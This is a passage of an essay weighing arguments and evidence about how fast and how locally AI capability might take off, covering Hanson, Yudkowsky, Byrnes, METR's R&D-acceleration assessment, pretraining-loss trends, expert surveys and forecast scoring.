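5. Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods harder, or when engineers combined many small contributions, as they did in IBM's Watson.

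The last two reasons fit language models well, since these have a small architecture and a vast amount of content. But Cyc, Lenat's attempt to supply the content, relied on people writing it by hand, and Hanson admitted that it still didn't learn fast. Language models got their content through a general learning method instead. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Hanson was right that a system's abilities would come mostly from its content. But Yudkowsky can fairly answer that one simple method turned out to cover a huge range of mental tasks, which we wouldn't expect if every insight were small and local.

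One reader of Hanson's post raised a different problem. Even if all insights are small, if an AI found 10 or 100 times as many each week as the best human researcher, its owners could gain a very large lead. On this view, takeoff depends more on how fast a machine can find insights than on how large they are.

### Improving one part out of many

The wide scope of intelligence matters because improving one part of a system may do little for the whole. The following illustration uses an imaginary mind that does its work through *n* modules, with the time for a task spread evenly over them. If a team doubles the speed of one module, that module's share of the time falls from 1/*n* to 1/(2*n*), and the whole mind becomes faster by a factor of:

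1/(1 − 1/(2*n*))

| Modules | Speed-up from doubling one module | Speed-up if that module took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Amdahl's law applies here too, with modules in place of processors. If a mind has 20 modules, even a huge improvement to one makes the mind only 5% faster. To double the mind's speed, a team would have to double the speed of all 20, and rival teams would probably make some of those improvements first.

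The answer changes if all the modules run on one learning algorithm, as they would if Cannell is right about the brain. A better algorithm would then improve every module at once, as in the first row of the table. So knowing whether the human mind is mostly inborn modules or mostly one general learner would help people judge how sudden a takeoff might be. The illustration also leaves out any effect one module has on another. A better memory could make reasoning more accurate as well as faster, and Goertzel hoped many such effects would add up to cognitive synergy in OpenCog.

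### Speed and copying

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012) that an intelligence explosion wouldn't need a secret insight. They considered the step from human-level AGI to a system 100 to 1,000 times beyond it. If a 1,000-fold gain came entirely from faster thinking, they wrote, a machine scientist could go from a schoolchild's knowledge of physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

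In their account, the explosion would start when an AGI could do AGI research. An AGI with only average human skills wouldn't be enough, because an average person can't design an AGI. But once one system had expert skills, people could copy it, run the copies faster and set them to work on the next design.

Loosemore and Goertzel then considered obstacles to this, including slow experiments, complex software, expensive hardware and the time signals take to cross a large computer. They didn't think any of these would stop an explosion. Slow experiments are the most serious of the four. A thousand copies thinking a thousand times faster still have to wait for a chemical reaction, or for a test model to finish training, although they can run many experiments side by side and choose them more carefully. Expensive hardware matters too, because if the first AGI needs one of the largest computers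 in the world, nobody can run a thousand copies of it until computing becomes cheaper.

Loosemore and Goertzel mainly address whether progress would be fast, and much less whether one project would leave all the others behind. They even thought that a climb to 1,000 times the human level over a century would count as an explosion of sorts. Hanson set aside the advantages of speed and copying because every team would have them. He could accept much of what Loosemore and Goertzel say about speed and still deny that a single project would take over the world.

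### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes expects a takeoff that is both sudden and local. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees and expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI, which nobody yet knows how to build.

Byrnes thinks the cortex repeats one learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units. Like Cannell, he argues that the plan for the brain has to be simple enough to fit into our genome, and he adds that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that our brains have a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack.

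Such a core would make much of today's engineering unnecessary. A person can work out how to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot and improve rapidly within a few hours, without a research project to adapt her brain to it. Byrnes expects copies of a single AGI design to learn industrial design or robotics in the same way, so developers wouldn't have to build a separate version for each job.

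Byrnes also expects training to take very little computing power. He guesses that a human-level AGI running at human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even to learn everything from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips doing 10¹⁵ operations a second each would finish in about 23 days, which is close to his estimate of a couple of weeks.

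Byrnes's most unusual prediction is that reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. *AI 2027*, which also predicts a fast takeoff, estimates that the same step will take millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the difference comes from how language models and brain-like AGI learn. Imitation made language models useful early, but a brain-like AGI would have to work its way up to understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. In his view, most of the difficulty would come before the system did anything impressive, and a system that could reach the human level could keep improving beyond it.

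He uses a formula from Bostrom to explain why this doesn't depend on AI improving itself:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system improves is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think AIs that do research will increase optimization power enormously. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm will make recalcitrance low. Cutting the difficulty to a tenth speeds up improvement as much as multiplying the effort by ten, and it doesn't require large numbers of AI researchers. Self-improvement could still happen later, but he thinks it would only shorten an already short period.

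That period would last between zero and two years. At the lower end, one training run could take a system from obscurity to superintelligence within a week. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the computing power, so governments that monitored only the giant data centres would miss most of the relevant work. Testing would also be difficult, because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards. If Byrnes is right, researchers need to solve alignment before such a system appears capable enough to need it.

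### Objections to a simple core

The most obvious objection is that if a far better kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in one sudden jump, but replies that some do. He cites wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier.

Neuroscientists have not found a simple core either, despite decades of work. They have dozens of contradictory theories about what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes treats this as a sign of how much there is to discover. He is right that nobody can have a complete theory yet, since it would let someone write a program with the abilities of a human cortex. But we would see the same confusion if the cortex had no simple core and relied on thousands of special arrangements. His argument from the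 genome doesn't rule this out, because the human genome's roughly three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, leave room for a much longer program than the one that defines a language model.

Another objection is that language models might reach superintelligence first. Byrnes doesn't expect them to get there at all, though he chose not to argue the point in that essay. He also doubted that language models would discover the new kind of AI themselves, expecting them to be useful tools for researchers, as search engines are. But he added that it would make little difference to him if they did, since his concern was the world after the discovery.

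Brains might also be close to the best that is physically possible, in which case copying one would take us no further than the human level. Byrnes answers that there is plenty of room for improvement. Besides the advantages in speed and copying that Sotala described, a machine could have more neurons than a person and care more about ideas than gossip. This is a good argument against human ability being a ceiling, but it does less to support the claim about the gaming card. A brain could be improvable in all those ways and still use energy so efficiently that matching it takes a large computer.

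The best criticism came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that someone will have an inefficient version of a new kind of AI before anyone has an efficient one. The inefficient version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of thought to match top experts, and companies would run it in the data centres they had already built for language models. They could also combine it with language models, or have it imitate people more than a brain does. The commenter expected that, more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, a much larger cluster would train a system that automated big parts of AI research.

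A simple design doesn't guarantee fast progress either. The commenter estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching today's systems still took many years. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimated that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. That improvement spans about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical player is from the average. Near the level of the best humans, the commenter expected AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. If that rate applied to the whole improvement, it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

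Byrnes had considered a version of this in the essay. He argued that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets a system be impressive but keeps it from becoming superintelligent throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he couldn't think of one. The commenter's 1,000-fold efficiency gap is a reasonable candidate. Byrnes thinks that once engineers understood the brain in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them close such a gap quickly. That may be right, though nobody has yet reached that understanding from those papers.

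Research on language models gives another reason to doubt that the breakthrough would come from somebody with a few chips. Many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient for a run of 10²⁵. A researcher working with toy models would hardly notice the benefit, but a large company would. Byrnes expects today's scaling curves to be irrelevant and could reply that a completely different algorithm would scale differently, but nobody can check that until the algorithm exists.

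### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. As of 2025 nobody had proved it, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. He pointed out that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant, as many proofs do. In the same way, the core of intelligence could be fairly simple and still take people a long time to discover.

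On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

The proof supports Byrnes's basic point, that a problem can go unsolved for well over a century and then be solved suddenly. It gives little support to his suggestion about elegance, because it is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000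 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Shorter proofs may exist, and mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

The way the proof was found is a bigger problem for Byrnes. He used the Riemann hypothesis to argue that someone might still discover an insight beyond language models, but a language model working with a mathematician then solved it. His comparison with search engines now looks too modest. If Claude can help settle the most famous open question in mathematics, models like it may well help find a better learning algorithm, and the companies that own the best models would have a head start over an isolated researcher with a gaming card. Williams fairly cautions that the intelligence needed for such proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that can prove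 the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle with a practical task like planning a wedding.

### A sudden drop in pretraining loss

If one architectural insight could transform AI, we might expect a sharp bend in some measure of progress. One appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. This loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Binz and colleagues used the same kind of score to test how well Centaur predicted people's choices.

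METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the scores use natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

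A bend like this could come from a powerful new insight, or from many ordinary improvements that were held up and then took effect together. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had spare computing power, so it could make several larger models in quick succession. If delayed improvements explain the bend, Hanson's view of innovation would survive, even though the graph looks like the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected.

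The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces along the way. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

More importantly, loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had about equal losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. When Anthropic published its own figures in December, its chief science officer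 stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

The indexes of overall capability didn't accelerate at the same point. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model might predict text much better than its predecessor but benefit less from extra thinking time. Until researchers resolve this discrepancy, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is poor evidence that intelligence is accelerating as much.

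Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass certain loss limits until they can monitor their models well enough. Such limits could slow a takeoff from bigger and better language models, but they would not affect the one Byrnes fears, because the small group in his scenario would be using a different kind of system and would probably not have signed the agreement.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

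A more direct test of the explosion that Loosemore and Goertzel described is whether AI is already feeding back into its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. It judged that AI's own work was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

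Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Her essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) treats capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, where labour and experiments matter equally:

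rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate without more experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The imaginary mind with two modules gives a much lower limit. If research time were split evenly between thinking and waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. The two models differ because the square-root model lets researchers make up for a lack of experiments by thinking harder, and the two-module model doesn't. Which model is closer to the truth matters a great deal for takeoff, because AI researchers could keep speeding up research indefinitely under the square-root model but would soon be stuck waiting for experiments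 under the two-module one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment rules out only the most extreme version of the second. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour must help. But a shortage of computing could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but still far from certain.

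Others doubt that AI agents doing research caused the doubling. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents weren't good enough to do much research. That speedup coincided with the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled about a year later, and each company sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method, but later. METR's judgement rests on evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see, and METR thinks other causes contributed at the start, so both accounts may be partly right.

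AI also performs much worse in ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on test scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 and 41 times those the companies recorded. A system that needs frequent help with everyday research can still speed it up, but it is far from the self-sufficient AGI researcher in Loosemore and Goertzel's argument.

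If nostalgebraist is right, training models to reason is the nearest thing recent AI has had to the kind of powerful insight Yudkowsky describes. It roughly doubled the pace of progress and put OpenAI ahead for a while, but then Anthropic overtook it. This is what Hanson would predict, and it counts against the idea that a single good insight lets one project leave all its rivals behind. However, Anthropic took about a year to catch up, which could be too long in a takeoff as fast as the one Byrnes expects.

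## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions during their debate, and enough time has passed to check most of them. Around the same time, other researchers surveyed AI experts on which methods would lead to human-level AI. Both records help us judge how well anyone foresaw the language-model agents of late 2026, and how much weight to give current predictions.

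### What experts thought would go into an AGI

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the second annual AGI conference. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary, they asked respondents what kind of technical work to prioritize. Respondents could choose a single technique, such as probability theory, neural networks, evolutionary learning, logic that handles uncertainty or a large store of hand-written knowledge. They could also choose an integrative design that combined several.

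Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?* that a majority of respondents favoured an integrative approach. Probability theory was the most popular single technique, but only a few respondents strongly supported it. The preference for integration partly reflects who was surveyed, because AGI conferences attracted people building integrative systems, such as Goertzel's own OpenCog.

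One respondent thought it would be easier to build a machine capable of creative science than one that imitated people, because boredom, a wandering mind and an interest in sex would only hinder a machine doing science. Most respondents doubted that $100 billion a year in funding would help much, and many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. But the strongest systems of late 2026 came from companies that spent enormous sums on computing.

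*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) came closest to asking whether AGI would resemble human minds. It collected 35 questionnaires at a conference on machine intelligence, a response rate of about 41%. Thirty-two people answered the question "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulated brain, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. These results are not significantly different from an even split, and philosophers answered much as computer scientists did.

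The respondents' answers would be hard to score even if a language model reached human-level intelligence tomorrow. Artificial neural networks took some inspiration from the brain, but a language model's training and memory are very different from a human's, so both of the larger groups could claim to have been right.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They received 170 answers. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents to select the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to developing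 one. Respondents could select as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that join many parts | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method nobody knew yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
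| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |

Language models needed neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together. At most 35.5% of respondents could have chosen all three, and more people chose cognitive architectures than chose any one of those three. The supporters of architectures were partly right, since engineers later built memory and control loops around language models, but by then the neural network had already supplied most of the ability.

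The question was also imprecise. The shares add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. An approach can also contribute to AGI without becoming part of it. Someone who ticked cognitive science may have expected a machine with human-like parts, or may only have expected psychologists to supply good tests, as they have for Google DeepMind's ten faculties. Müller and Bostrom thought the particular options didn't matter much, and included the question partly to get people thinking before asking them for dates.

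Responses differed greatly between groups on one item, brain emulation, which got 46% among people who had attended the AGI conferences and 0% among the most cited authors. About two-thirds of all answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted, so the overall figure of 29% for brain emulation mostly reflects how many AGI enthusiasts replied.

The same survey asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching the human level. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within 30. Even the AGI group put the two-year figure at only 15%. Most experts in 2013 therefore thought a sudden takeoff unlikely, though few would have ruled it out.

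### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students and 67% worked mainly in academia. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning.

Of those who answered a question about the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said at least three-quarters. Yet only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. These answers are compatible, but they suggest that respondents understood "symbolic" differently.

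It's also unclear how anyone would measure the percentage. Claude, a neural network, helped find the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean, a symbolic system, checked it. A supporter of symbolic methods could count this as a success for hybrid systems, while an opponent could say the network did the reasoning and Lean only checked the result.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports the survey's best-known result, that 76% of the 475 researchers thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The survey question was broader and covered scaling up current AI approaches in general. Respondents also chose their topics, so the 76% is probably a share of those who picked the AGI questions rather than all 475.

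Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to organize the report, explained the doubts to Live Science. He said current methods all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through once in one direction. Such circuits, he said, have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and they leave gaps. He gave the example of supposedly superhuman Go programs that ordinary players can easily beat. A single pass does limit what a network can do, but a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back isn't confined to a single pass, and developers were already training models to do this.

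The article also described benchmark scores as levelling off and said GPT-5 had never appeared. GPT-5 came out later that year, and scores rose steeply. The researchers could still be right that current approaches won't reach AGI, but the apparent stall in progress is no longer a reason to doubt scaling.

### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, covers about 700 pages of debate and later summaries from 2008 to 2013. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether a believer in Yudkowsky's view or in Hanson's would have been more surprised by what happened next. These are the five predictions the reviewer found fairly easy to judge.

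| Issue | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc's hand-coded knowledge | Almost no chance of working | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first | AI | Brain emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Sharing what AIs have learned | Very hard | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Sharing improvements to AIs | They mostly stay in one project | They spread | Hanson |
| Main source of progress | Better algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

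Cyc stores facts as links between named items. "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a "works-as" link from Bob to engineer, and an inference engine chains such facts into proofs. The company behind Cyc claims it has 25 million axioms. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import this knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it can still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc could do little except perhaps some counting and simple logic.

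A language model does better on a version of this test because it receives words as arbitrary code numbers and learns from vast amounts of text how people use them. The reviewer grants that Cyc still has customers and that people can audit its conclusions, but finds that machine learning surpasses it at nearly everything. The evidence for that verdict has since grown stronger, as none of the leading systems of late 2026 depends on Cyc. Hanson's wider bet on content has done much better than his bet on Cyc.

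The reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a little credit on emulation, because both men were very unsure about dates. By late 2026 the gap between AI and emulation had widened, since AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and nobody had emulated a human brain. This prediction matters for structural resemblance because an emulation would have a human structure by definition.

The reviewer called Hanson the clear winner on whether AIs can share what they have learned, but this verdict is disputable. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages, even if they had the same architecture. The reviewer replied that nearly everyone now uses the same architecture, the transformer, and that people can merge two image generators with the same architecture and training data by averaging their parameters. Commenters objected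 that two language models can't simply exchange knowledge this way, and that companies mostly retrain their systems without reusing old ones.

Developers have since found it easier to transfer knowledge between AI systems as text. One model can learn from another's written answers, and an agent can read notes that a different agent saved. Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained networks can't swap their internal concepts directly, but this has mattered less than he expected because they can communicate in English, as people do. This favours Hanson's view of takeoff, since knowledge that spreads as text helps rivals catch up.

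Improvements to the systems have also spread, though not immediately. If nostalgebraist is right about why Anthropic sped up, the benefits of training models to reason took about a year to reach it from OpenAI. A shared architecture makes an idea easy to copy, but a company can still keep it secret for a while.

The clearest verdict concerned computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the reviewer notes that the computing power used to train machine-learning systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase, and that this growth was nearly always key to better performance.

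The verdict needs some qualification as of late 2026. Anthropic's recent speed-up came without faster growth in training compute, so better methods seem to account for more of the progress than they did in the 2010s. But researchers developed those methods on huge clusters, which is far from Yudkowsky's picture of a program in a basement. His claim about the desktop also remains untested in one sense, because it was about what a computer could run if somebody knew the right program. Nobody has found such a program in 18 years, which is some evidence against his claim and against Byrnes's estimate of one gaming card, but it doesn't refute either.

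The reviewer declined to judge whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about AI's need for human knowledge. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level in 2017 without studying any human games. But GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large share of everything people have written. One commenter sided with Hanson on this point, partly because existing systems relied on imitation and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. The second reason no longer holds because models now make original discoveries, although they still start from human text.

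Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate that simple designs would work across many domains, giving the example that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the example. Yudkowsky may have said something similar, but the search shows why it's risky to let forecasters judge their own predictions from memory.

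The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall, but would have accepted any verdict from a draw to a clear win for him. One commenter instead credited Yudkowsky with predicting the arrival of very general architectures, and Hanson with predicting the importance of computing power and massive investment. With so few predictions, the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

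### How recent forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more precise forecasts in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

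The least accurate predictions were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September 2026.

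Todd thinks he made two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the new rate and the old one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable step from 10% is to 20% rather than 12%.

"Almost everyone" is a little strong for the earlier part of the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points too low. The largest errors in mathematics came in 2026.

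Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, where AI does much better than in ordinary work. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and his forecast of the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high. The record therefore supports the claim that people underestimate how fast AI will master well-defined tests, but it is weaker evidence that they underestimate its effects on the world.

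In March 2025 Todd predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and the tools and control loops that turn a model into an agent. All four were still working in October 2026. The tools and control loops are architecture in a sense that Soar's designers would recognize. Todd's scores don't show how much of the progress came from each source.

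Forecasters could have avoided many of their recent errors by extending a trend line. They can't do that for a kind of AI that nobody has built, so we can't use Todd's scores or the surveys to judge whether Byrnes is right to expect it.
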